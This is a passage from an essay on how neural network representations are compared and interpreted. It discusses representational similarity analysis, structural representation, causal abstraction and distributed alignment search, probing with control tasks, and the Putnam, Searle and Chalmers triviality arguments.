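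Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar contents could substitute for identical ones. "Nixon is dead" is true if Nixon is dead, but not if he is in a coma, even though being in a coma is similar to being dead. Someone who wants a diamond may not want a stone that looks like one. Shea replies that a theory of similar content can include identical content as a limiting case. Two copies of a network with the same starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would correlate at exactly 1.

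Geometry plays a smaller role in Shea's own theory. Activation vectors in a trained network tend to form clusters, and he treats each cluster as a vehicle whose content is a property that its samples share and that matters for the network's task. On this view, single units have no meanings of their own, so adding a hidden unit doesn't add a dimension of meaning, contrary to what Fodor and Lepore had assumed. If two networks were trained on the same task and samples, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is enough to show that their clusters share contents, but a low score doesn't show that the contents differ, because the same clusters could be arranged differently in each network.

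Townsend's small face networks look like such a case. On Shea's theory they all represent the same ten people, while on Churchland's they share very little content because the solids have different shapes. Shea's answer seems better, because the networks named nearly all the photographs correctly. If so, the distances help identify the vehicles and are evidence of shared content, but they don't constitute that content.

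### Stand-ins for representations

Roskies (2021), in *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, defends a modest version of the evidential view. She points out that "representational" in "representational geometry" is a mathematical term. A point in such a space is a representation in the sense that matters to psychology only if there is a physical vehicle with a content that science can explain. The vehicle must have a function for the organism, another part of the system must use it, and it must be capable of being wrong.

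Brain scans meet only some of these requirements. One voxel can contain millions of neurons, and the scanner doesn't record their firing directly. Roskies therefore calls the patterns in a scan "proxy vehicles", since they stand in for the neural states that do the representing. She calls the representations "provisional" because a scan shows that a pattern accompanies a stimulus or response, but not that it causes anything.

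Roskies thinks that RSA tells us something about how the brain organises its representations on a large scale. A machine-learning classifier can show that a brain region distinguishes faces from houses, but it may succeed by using any difference between the patterns of activity. RSA describes how all the patterns relate to one another, and researchers can compare these relations with those a theory predicts. She argues that RSA compares favourably with a classic experiment that psychologists already accept as evidence of representation.

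In an artificial network, the analyst records the activation vector itself, so no proxy is needed, but the representations remain provisional.

### Maps in the head

Other philosophers think that structure can determine what is represented as well as provide evidence of it. A structural representation represents something by sharing its structure, as a map does. Townsend describes how Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie apply this idea to artificial networks. On their account, the points in a hidden layer have contents because the similarities and differences among them mirror those among the things represented. Thomson and Piccinini, in *Neural Representations Observed*, are among those who think the brain has structural representations.

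Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has observed such representations in the brain. The argument uses a standard definition by Paweł Gładziejewski, which sets four conditions:

1. The vehicle has the same structure as its target.
2. This similarity guides the system's actions, so that a better match makes success more likely.
3. It can do so when the target isn't affecting the vehicle, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip with a map of Tokyo.
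4. The system can detect the vehicle's errors.

The first condition requires that each relevant part of the vehicle correspond to one part of the target, and that a relation among the vehicle's parts correspond to a relation among the target's parts. Facchin considers single neurons, maps in the brain and activation spaces, and concludes that none qualifies.

The definition makes it hard to treat a dissimilarity matrix as the network's own map. Facchin stresses that the similarity must hold between one vehicle and its target, not between a set of vehicles and a set of targets. A map of the Alps shows Mont Blanc and the Italian plain on the same sheet. But an image network given a picture of a dog produces one activation vector. The vector's parts are the outputs of single units, which needn't correspond to parts of the dog. The distance between the dog and cat vectors relates the network's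 present state to one it isn't in, and only the analyst, who has recorded both, has them together.

However, the arrangement of possible states can affect what a network does even if it occupies them one at a time. In the apes and onions example, the network treated gorillas somewhat like chimpanzees because their patterns overlapped. Such a network is more like a thermometer than a map, since a thermometer shows one temperature at a time but its possible readings have the same order as the temperatures. Whether this counts as structural representation depends on how strictly we apply the definition, and Facchin acknowledges that other definitions exist. Even under the strict definition, the brain could contain representations of some other kind.

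### Colour words and odd ones out

Most of these arguments concern networks with a few dozen units. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that Churchland's account still fits large language models, since they too consist of layers of units joined by weights. Researchers have extended his kind of comparison to much larger networks.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared the vectors that language models trained only on text gave to colour words with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances reflect how different two colours look. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. Text alone therefore carries some information about how colours relate. But the match depended partly on which other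 words a colour word tends to appear with, so the models may have learned patterns in how people talk about colours without representing how colours look.

More recent work compares networks with human judgments directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, showed people three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The network's odd one out is the picture that remains after pairing the two whose activation vectors are closest to each other. Some trials used broadly different things, some used three pictures from the same category, and others tested the boundaries between categories. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time.

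| Type of trial | Networks before fine-tuning | Networks after fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

(Networks can score higher than people because the right answer is the majority's choice, which individuals don't always share.)

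Classifiers did well at category boundaries, but one image classifier scored 36 per cent on broadly different things, barely better than guessing. Like Townsend's small face networks, it had learned which pictures belong together but not how people relate the groups. Two large multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision networks did before those networks were fine-tuned.

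Muttenthaler and colleagues produced the improvement by first adjusting one vision network's activation space to predict human choices. They then used that network to generate many artificial judgments about other pictures, and trained the remaining networks to reproduce those judgments. The networks also became more similar to one another. Because the researchers trained the networks to resemble people, the improvement is not evidence that networks come to do so without help.

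The result helps separate the two claims about content. Before fine-tuning, one network's vectors for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. After fine-tuning, they were close to those for other animals. If position constitutes content, the network's lizard concept changed. If position is only evidence of content, the network may have represented lizards all along and later learned more about what they are like. The second description seems more natural, since a child can likewise learn that whales are mammals and still be thinking about whales.

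The new arrangement also had practical effects. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the networks' activations with one example per class, fine-tuning improved results in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Distances between concepts can therefore affect what a network learns next, even if they don't determine what its concepts are about.

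### Do networks converge?

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) collects evidence that systems trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings arrive at a shared geometry. Some of this evidence avoids the assumption Laakso and Cottrell made when they paired points by stimulus. Schnaus and colleagues gave an algorithm the distances among a vision model's categories and the distances among a language model's words, without telling it which word belonged to which category. The algorithm had to find the pairing that made the two sets of distances agree best.

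With ten categories there are about 3.6 million possible pairings, few enough to check all of them, and the best one was completely correct in some of the tests. A faster method, used to classify pictures without any labelled examples, was right 51.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Relations alone are therefore sometimes enough to identify which concept is which, as Churchland's account requires. They weren't enough in the earlier example of four pictures, because swapping cat with truck and dog with car left every distance unchanged.

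A few known pairs make the task easier. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some words paired with pictures, then had it match two new words to two new pictures by their relations to the known ones. It matched them correctly about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and 90 per cent with 83. It did better when it learned the concepts in roughly the order children do than when the order was random.

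Other results that Ramidi and Scharp cite are much weaker. A study by He and colleagues compared word vectors with electrical activity in the brains of people listening to stories. The average correlation was about 0.057 for a model that gives each word one fixed vector and 0.086 for one that takes context into account. By themselves, these figures show only a slight resemblance, though the noise ceiling for such recordings may be low.

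The best-known explanation for convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. They argued that as networks improve, their representations approach a shared statistical model of the reality that produces both pictures and text. As evidence, they reported that an item's nearest neighbours in better language models overlapped more with its nearest neighbours in vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they left open whether this was strong agreement. If each item has ten neighbours among about 1,000 items, chance would give 0.01. A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ.

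Ramidi and Scharp accept that a shared structure exists but reject the conclusion that it belongs to a fundamental level of reality. The methods that turn data into vectors might produce some of it. The structure might also depend on how human brains process information, or on the environments in which people live. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so a text model and an image model do not provide independent evidence about the world.

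The choice of similarity measure also matters. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the literature as "hopelessly replete" with competing ways to measure similarity between neural systems. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures rise as networks get wider or deeper, even without a real increase in similarity. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Text and image models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. For Churchland's solids to match, the distances would have to match as well.

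## The view that a concept counts only if the network uses it

Most of the evidence that networks share a geometry comes from recording their activation vectors and comparing them. On a stricter view, such comparisons show that the vectors carry similar information, but not that either network represents anything. The later layers might ignore the information, and a network has a concept only if it uses the state that carries it. (Baker and colleagues place this requirement at Level 3.)

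Activity that a network doesn't use can even dominate a dissimilarity matrix. Suppose the idle unit in the small network from the first section, which only copied z, had ten times the output. It would then separate any two inputs that differ in z by at least 10, while the two useful units separate inputs by at most 1.41. The matrix would mostly reflect z, although the network's answers don't depend on the idle unit. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) lists related criticisms of correlational methods, including their sensitivity to irrelevant variables and to a few large directions of variation.

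### Three criteria and one state

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation vector a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants a sense of the word that helps explain why a network succeeds or fails. She takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science:

1. Information: the activations carry information about a property of the input.
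2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation vector could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The hierarchical equality task is a simple test case. Given four objects, the goal is to decide whether the first two and the last two either both match or both differ, which can be written as (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The answer is yes for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but no for A, B, C, C. Psychologists use the task to test abstract reasoning because it requires comparing two relations. A natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the last pair matches, and then checks whether they agree.

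Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network for this task. In a simplified version, each object is the number 0 or 1 and the hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = relu(x₃ − x₄)
h₄ = relu(x₄ − x₃)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they differ, and h₃ + h₄ encodes the last pair in the same way. Later units compute the absolute difference between the two sums, which is 0 for yes and 1 for no.

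The proposal is that the state of h₃ and h₄ represents "the last pair match". Harding tests whether a state carries such information by training a probe and checking it on new inputs. Here, a probe that adds the outputs of h₃ and h₄ is always right.

To test for use, she makes the state less informative about the property while leaving other information alone. If we set h₃ and h₄ to 0.25 each, their sum is 0.5 whether or not the last pair match. The final result is then 0.5 for every input, halfway between yes and no, as we would expect if the network had lost this one fact. (The change also erases which of the two objects was larger, but nothing later in the network depends on that.)

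To test for misrepresentation, she moves the state towards the true value and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a fault makes h₃ output 1 when the last two objects are both 1. The later units then compute as if the two objects differed. Setting h₃ back to 0 corrects the answer, so the faulty state misrepresented the pair.

The output must change in an expected way, as well as get worse or better. In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a language model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural brings both to 50 per cent, the model was using that information. If "was" goes to 99 per cent and "were" to 1 per cent, the output may be worse, but the model is still treating the subject as singular.

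Harding treats the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying use to a particular task makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. It also drops the third criterion, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and so need not be part of a test for representation.

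The third criterion is also hard to apply to a network that makes mistakes. Suppose a trained network wrongly treats one pair of different objects as the same. We could say that it follows the natural algorithm but misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly follows a slightly different algorithm with an exception for that pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer the first description. The natural algorithm is simpler, and a larger system might treat the network's answer for that pair as an error and tend to correct it. Both reasons depend on more than what the network does on this task.

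### Removing a concept from a shared pattern

In a trained network, each unit usually helps encode several properties, so switching off units to remove one property damages the others too. Harding therefore defines removal in terms of probes. The intervention must make the property harder for every plausible probe to decode, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode it. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

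An experimenter can only approximately remove a property from a network's representation, and can go wrong in two ways. If the later layers use the property in a form that the probes missed, removing what the probes found may have no effect, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the property. If the removal also scrambles the grammar of the sentence, the output will get worse even if the network doesn't use the property. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and comparing the removal with random changes of the same size.

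Lovering and Pavlick (2022) encountered the first difficulty in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, which tested five image networks on 18 made-up classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of edge. Probes could find the same component concept in different classes, and removing one concept left the others readable. The networks failed the causal tests, in which removing a concept should disrupt only the labels that depend on it. But each removal deleted only the most prominent direction for the concept, so the networks may still have used the concept through other directions. Lovering and Pavlick left the causal question open until better tools were available.

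### Swapping instead of removing

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies some activations from the source run into the base run, and lets the later layers continue from there. Unlike the 0.25s above, the copied values are ones the network produces in normal operation.

In the hand-built network, suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1, for which the answer is no, and the source input is 1, 0, 0, 0. The last two values match only in the source. If we copy h₃ and h₄ from the source, the answer should change to yes under the natural algorithm, since both pairs now count as matching. The network's output is also yes, because both sums are 0.

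The general relation between a network and an algorithm is causal abstraction. In the definition given by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, it holds when

τ(L with intervention i, on input x) = H with intervention τ(i), on input τ(x)

for every input and every intervention that the alignment covers. Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and τ is the alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Trained networks rarely satisfy this perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

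Swapping units fails when the variables are spread across them. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a two-unit network for "p and q", where true is 1 and false is 0:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The answer is true if the output is positive. Each unit mixes p and q, because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Suppose we want to change p from false to true in the base input and leave q alone:

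| State | h₁, h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: p false, q true | −0.34, 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source: p true, q true | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60, 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with h₂ from the source | −0.34, 1.28 | −0.86 | false |
| Base with the rotated coordinate for p from the source | 0.60, 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The algorithm predicts "true" after the swap, but copying either unit alone gives "false". If we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate becomes p and the second becomes q. Copying only the first coordinate and then restoring the original axes gives "true", as predicted.

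### Distributed alignment search

Here we knew the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples:

1. Choose an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Run a base input and a source input, and record both activation vectors at that layer.
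3. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
4. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, and keep the rest.
5. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its computation.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.
7. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure how often the predictions are right.

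Steps 3 to 5 amount to

new = R⁻¹((1 − D)R·base + D·R·source)

where D keeps the coordinates being swapped and sets the others to zero. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Since R can only rotate or reflect the space, it can't stretch any of the axes or add a computation of its own.

### The result on hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of ReLU units on the equality task. Each object was a random list of numbers. The networks made no errors on objects they hadn't seen, so they hadn't just memorised which objects matched. The researchers then tested three algorithms that all solve the task but store different intermediate results.

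| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Blocks of neighbouring units | Units closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Only the first equality | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The table shows the best interchange intervention accuracy in the first layer. Guessing would score about 0.50. None of the tested groupings of units matched the algorithm with both equalities, but a rotation of the layer matched it perfectly. The match worsened in the second layer and had almost disappeared by the third, presumably because the network had already combined the two relations into an answer.

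The search covered only blocks of units with neighbouring numbers, and the numbering of units is arbitrary. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32, but the runtime comparison lists only 32 alignments tested. The search also missed at least one better grouping, the units closest to the learned rotation, which scored 0.73. The experiment shows that a rotation works extremely well, but it doesn't rule out a good grouping of units.

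The perfect score came from a layer of 16 units in which each equality took up eight dimensions, so the two variables filled the whole layer. With only one dimension each, the score was 0.88. The network may therefore not have compared the objects yet at that layer. If the first eight dimensions only stored the first two objects, swapping those dimensions would still change the answer correctly.

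Geiger and colleagues tested this by searching the part that encoded the first equality for a smaller part that encoded the first object. The best score was 0.51, which suggests that the layer stored the relation but not the objects.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The ninth layer seemed to contain a variable for whether the first of these two words entails the second, with a score of 1.00. But this part of the layer could be split into the identities of the two words, with scores of up to 0.98. The model was passing along the identities of the words, and the swap had made this look like a representation of whether one entails the other.

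A learned rotation might also succeed by exploiting accidental structure in the network. In untrained networks of ordinary size, the search couldn't raise the score above chance, but it could when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. The scores in the table are the best of three runs and come from the data used to fit the rotations. The risk of overfitting is smaller than this suggests, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles and the researchers fitted it to 640,000 examples.

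A more general argument also supports testing a fixed rotation on new inputs. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine a researcher who predicts the effect of an intervention and, whenever the prediction fails, says that the experimenter must have intervened on something else. Her model can never be wrong, because she counts an action as the right intervention only if it gives the expected result. Distributed alignment search also chooses its rotation because the swaps give the expected results. Swaps can test the proposed algorithm only after the researcher has fixed which swap counts as changing which variable.

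### What swapping adds to similarity analysis

An analyst could also test the equality hypothesis with RSA. The hypothesis predicts four clusters of inputs, one for each combination of matching and differing pairs, and a high correlation would show that the layer separates them. A successful swap also shows that the later layers respond to each variable as the algorithm specifies.

This also helps predict what the network will do with new inputs. If it really compares two relations, it should handle a pair of arrows as well as a pair of faces, as long as it can tell up from down. Geiger, Harding and Icard report related evidence from Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located by linear methods helped predict how well language models would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the new versions changed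 the currency.

To make a swap, the analyst has to pick a subspace and say which variable it carries, which gives the concept a location again. RSA doesn't require that choice. The claim tested by a swap is stronger than the one RSA tests, but the test can fail for more reasons. A low score might mean that the network doesn't use the concept, or that the analyst chose the wrong layer, the wrong number of dimensions or the wrong algorithm. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes one of these choices by learning the number of dimensions along with the rotation, and applies the method to the language model Alpaca.

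A low score could also mean that no subspace holds the variable. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the direction of a vector encoded the symbol, while its size encoded the position in the sequence. If the same symbol appears in two positions, both copies lie along one line, and a rotation can't separate them. More flexible maps would help, but with no limits on the maps, nearly any network can be made to match any algorithm.

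Swaps can also be used to compare two networks, as RSA does with distances. Grant learns a separate rotation for each network, copies the chosen coordinates from one to the other, and checks whether the second network then behaves as if the copied value were its own. The swap has to work in both directions. In counting tasks, some networks had to repeat the number of items they had seen, while others had to give its remainder after division by 4 or round it to a multiple of 3. All the networks did their tasks almost perfectly, but Grant found that recurrent networks could encode numbers differently depending on the task.

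Model stitching, an older method, trains a one-way map from one network's activations to another's later layers. Grant considers this too weak as evidence of similarity, partly because the map can use activity that the first network ignores. Other researchers have successfully stitched together networks trained on quite different tasks.

### Information without proven use

Many scientists can't run these experiments, because in a living brain they can rarely replace one pattern of activity with another precisely enough, and stimulating a region usually affects many circuits at once. Baker and colleagues reply on their behalf that information has scientific value even when nobody has shown that the brain uses it. If a brain area contains information about faces in a form that a simple readout could recover, this helps explain how the brain could recognise faces. Further experiments can then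 test whether it does so this way.

Requiring use can also exclude states that matter later. Someone might memorise a foreign phrase by sound without knowing what it means. The stored pattern does little for them at first, but it may help them understand the phrase once they have learned more of the language. A researcher who studied only states that currently affect behaviour would miss the pattern's role in that learning.

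For some engineering purposes, a signal that the brain isn't using may even be preferable. A brain-computer interface could control a robotic arm with activity that tracks an intended movement without driving any muscle. However, studies of macaques suggest that the activity patterns an animal can use to control such a device are largely limited to well-established ones. Baker and colleagues think these patterns are probably well established because they already have important effects in the brain, so whether the brain uses a signal may matter for these devices too.

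## The objection that the interpreter supplies the concept

Probes and alignment maps translate a network's activations into terms the analyst chose beforehand. When a translation works, the concept might have come from either the network or the translation.

Suppose a network produces a different activation vector for each of 92 photographs. An interpreter could list the vectors produced by photographs of dogs, call each one a "dog state", and use the list to identify every dog photograph without error. The same method would work for "photographs taken on a Tuesday", and it would work on the states of a camera's sensor, which recognises nothing. There are 2⁹², or about 5 × 10²⁷, ways to sort 92 photographs into two labelled groups, and a list can be made for each. If the interpreter may use any list, every system with enough distinct states has every concept, so we learn nothing about this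 particular network by successfully reading "dog" from it.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, raises a milder objection. He thinks much interpretability research assumes that networks represent the world in more detail than anyone has established, so the evidence doesn't determine which interpretation is correct. The more radical objection is much older than modern neural networks.

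### Newman on structure

Bertrand Russell held that we can know the structure of the external world but nothing else about it. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. Two systems have the same structure, in Russell's sense, if we can pair their members so that related members of one always go with related members of the other. For example, a diagram has the same structure as a group of people if it has a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. Newman's argument runs as follows:

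1. If we know only structure, all we can say is that some relation gives the things in the world a certain structure, W.
2. A relation between pairs of things is just a set of pairs, so we can create one by listing whichever pairs we like.
3. By listing suitable pairs, we can find structure W in any collection that has the right number of members.
4. Our knowledge of the world therefore comes down to how many things it contains.

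Four people can form a ring in which each knows two neighbours but not the person opposite. Four stones in a field form the same ring if we list the right pairs of stones and call the two stones in each pair "linked".

Under Newman's argument, claims about structure are still informative when they concern "a given, definite, relation", such as being acquainted. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On one, we know only how many objects there are, as Newman said. On the other, we know how the objects are related but not which objects they are, and this knowledge is far from trivial.

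The same difficulty arises in neuroscience. In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) asked researchers what they meant by a representation and received 102 sets of answers. Some respondents described it as a map or mirror of the thing represented. Vilarroya objects that a patient enough researcher could find a mapping between any two patterns.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

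In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages, s₁ to s₇, each containing all the physical states that the rock passes through in that minute.
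3. Choose a program, such as one that alternates between two states, A and B.
4. Define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
5. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, exactly as the program requires.

The same method works for any program of this kind that takes no input. Putnam extended the argument to programs with inputs and outputs by claiming that a system with the right outward behaviour has every internal organisation that could produce that behaviour. If that were true, there would be no fact about whether an image classifier uses a concept of "dog" or gets the same answers some other way.

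In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture first published in 1990 (Searle, 2002), the philosopher John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor. On the textbook definition, a computer is anything whose states we can label with 0s and 1s, and we can label the states of anything this way. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same form as Wordstar. On this definition, a big enough wall runs every program, including any that the brain runs.

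Searle accepted that a stricter definition, such as one requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. He thought this would miss the main problem, which is that a voltage is a 1 or a 0 only if somebody treats it that way, whatever its physical properties.

### Chalmers's demand for causal structure

*Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen responses to arguments like these, most of which add restrictions on the mapping. Chalmers requires a system to be disposed to follow the program, whatever actually happens. If the program goes from state A to state B, the system would have to do the same however it had got into A. Putnam's construction describes only one seven-minute history. If the surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that isn't on any of the lists. The construction also leaves out the parts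 of the program that the rock never reached.

Chalmers shows that this isn't enough. If the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it, Putnam's method works again for every program without inputs. Programs with inputs need a device that also records every input it receives. Suppose such a device also has a dial and always outputs 0. Its record differs for every sequence of inputs, so we can label each record as a step in testing whether a number is prime. The device then counts as a prime tester that outputs 0 regardless of the result.

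His solution is to require the right parts as well as the right sequence of states. A program's state becomes a list of components, each in its own physical region, and the components must affect one another as the program specifies, whatever combination of states they are in. Labels invented to fit one history usually fail when the components are in a different combination. A false implementation could meet the requirement only if every component kept a record of all the others. With three components, those records would become about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer in 100 steps.

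Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program. Even if that matters for theories of mental states, going through the same states isn't enough for having a concept. Someone who has the concept "dog" can recognise dogs they haven't seen before, and a record of past states doesn't show that ability.

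Distributed representations are harder for Chalmers to accommodate because he requires each variable to have its own region. In the two-unit network for "p and q", each variable was spread over both units. Chalmers recognises that his requirement may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can also move a value from place to place. But he argues that some independence condition is necessary, since without one an arbitrary relabelling could again qualify. A rotation that separates p from q might satisfy a weaker condition, but then someone has to decide which transformations to allow.

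Geiger and colleagues, who restate Chalmers's idea as causal abstraction, use an example to show why this decision matters. Suppose a machine for the hierarchical equality task stores whether the first pair match and whether the final answer is true. These are both true or both false exactly when the last pair match, so we can redescribe the machine as storing whether each pair matches, without losing any information. If we redefine the interventions accordingly, the new description predicts all their effects correctly. But the two descriptions differ on whether the machine has already combined the two equalities into an answer. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser limits on mappings may "admit an excess of representational claims", and a theorem about alignment maps, discussed later, makes the problem much more general.

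Chalmers's account therefore excludes rocks and walls but can allow several descriptions of the same network. He accepts that one system can run several programs at once. An observer can choose which program to talk about, but whether the system runs it is still a matter of fact. This seems a good answer to Searle, as long as the observer doesn't also choose the limits on the mapping to get the result they want.

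### Who recognises the dog?

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, argues that the triviality arguments fail for reasons of computational complexity. Somebody has to work out what Wordstar would do before they can pair its states with the movements of the wall's molecules, so constructing the translation takes a lot of computation.

The retina raises the same issue in a real system, because its signals contain information about objects in a form that is hard to extract. Suppose we replaced the later stages of the brain's visual processing with an artificial network trained to name objects from retinal signals. The network could succeed with objects and views that were not in its training data. If that success showed that the retina represents "dog", then a camera would represent "dog" too, because we could attach a similar network to the camera. It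 is more natural to say that the added network recognises the dog.

Testing a decoder on new pictures rules out arbitrary concepts, such as "taken on a Tuesday", which a decoder could only have memorised. The test matters even for weighted sums, which can fit almost any grouping when there are many more units than photographs. But passing it doesn't show whether the system or the decoder did most of the computation, since a powerful decoder of retinal signals would also pass.

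Baker and colleagues point out that most people's brains contain a decoder that can recognise objects from retinal signals. One could therefore say that a person's retina represents objects for that person but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power. On that view, what a state represents depends partly on who reads it. Restricting decoders to weighted sums avoids this result, but Baker and colleagues suggest that the limit may not suit brains. It may be too strict because a single neuron can do more than add up its inputs, or too loose because a neuron connects to relatively few others and so may be unable to compute a sum that an analyst can.

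### Testing the probe on nonsense

Researchers who study language models have tried to measure the decoder's contribution. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. The probes had to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possible tags.

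For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can't use grammar to predict these tags. It has to identify each word and memorise its tag, so its accuracy indicates how much it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

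| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums only | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points better than weighted sums on real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. In a second task, which involved grammatical links between words, a probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0 per cent on random links and 92.3 per cent on real ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, is a popular way to limit probes, but it didn't reliably make them more selective.

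Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which would help a probe memorise tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised the random tasks as too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best probe for that task is one that memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probing method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective of the methods compared, although another experiment in the same paper suggested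 the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that a network can't contain information about a random task. This seems right, because a vector that identifies a word also determines the word's random tag for anyone who has the list of tags.

### Charging for the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have a network's activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she has to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

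If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send Bob that label. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.01. With no probe and 45 equally likely labels, each takes about 5.5 bits. But Bob doesn't start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe it.

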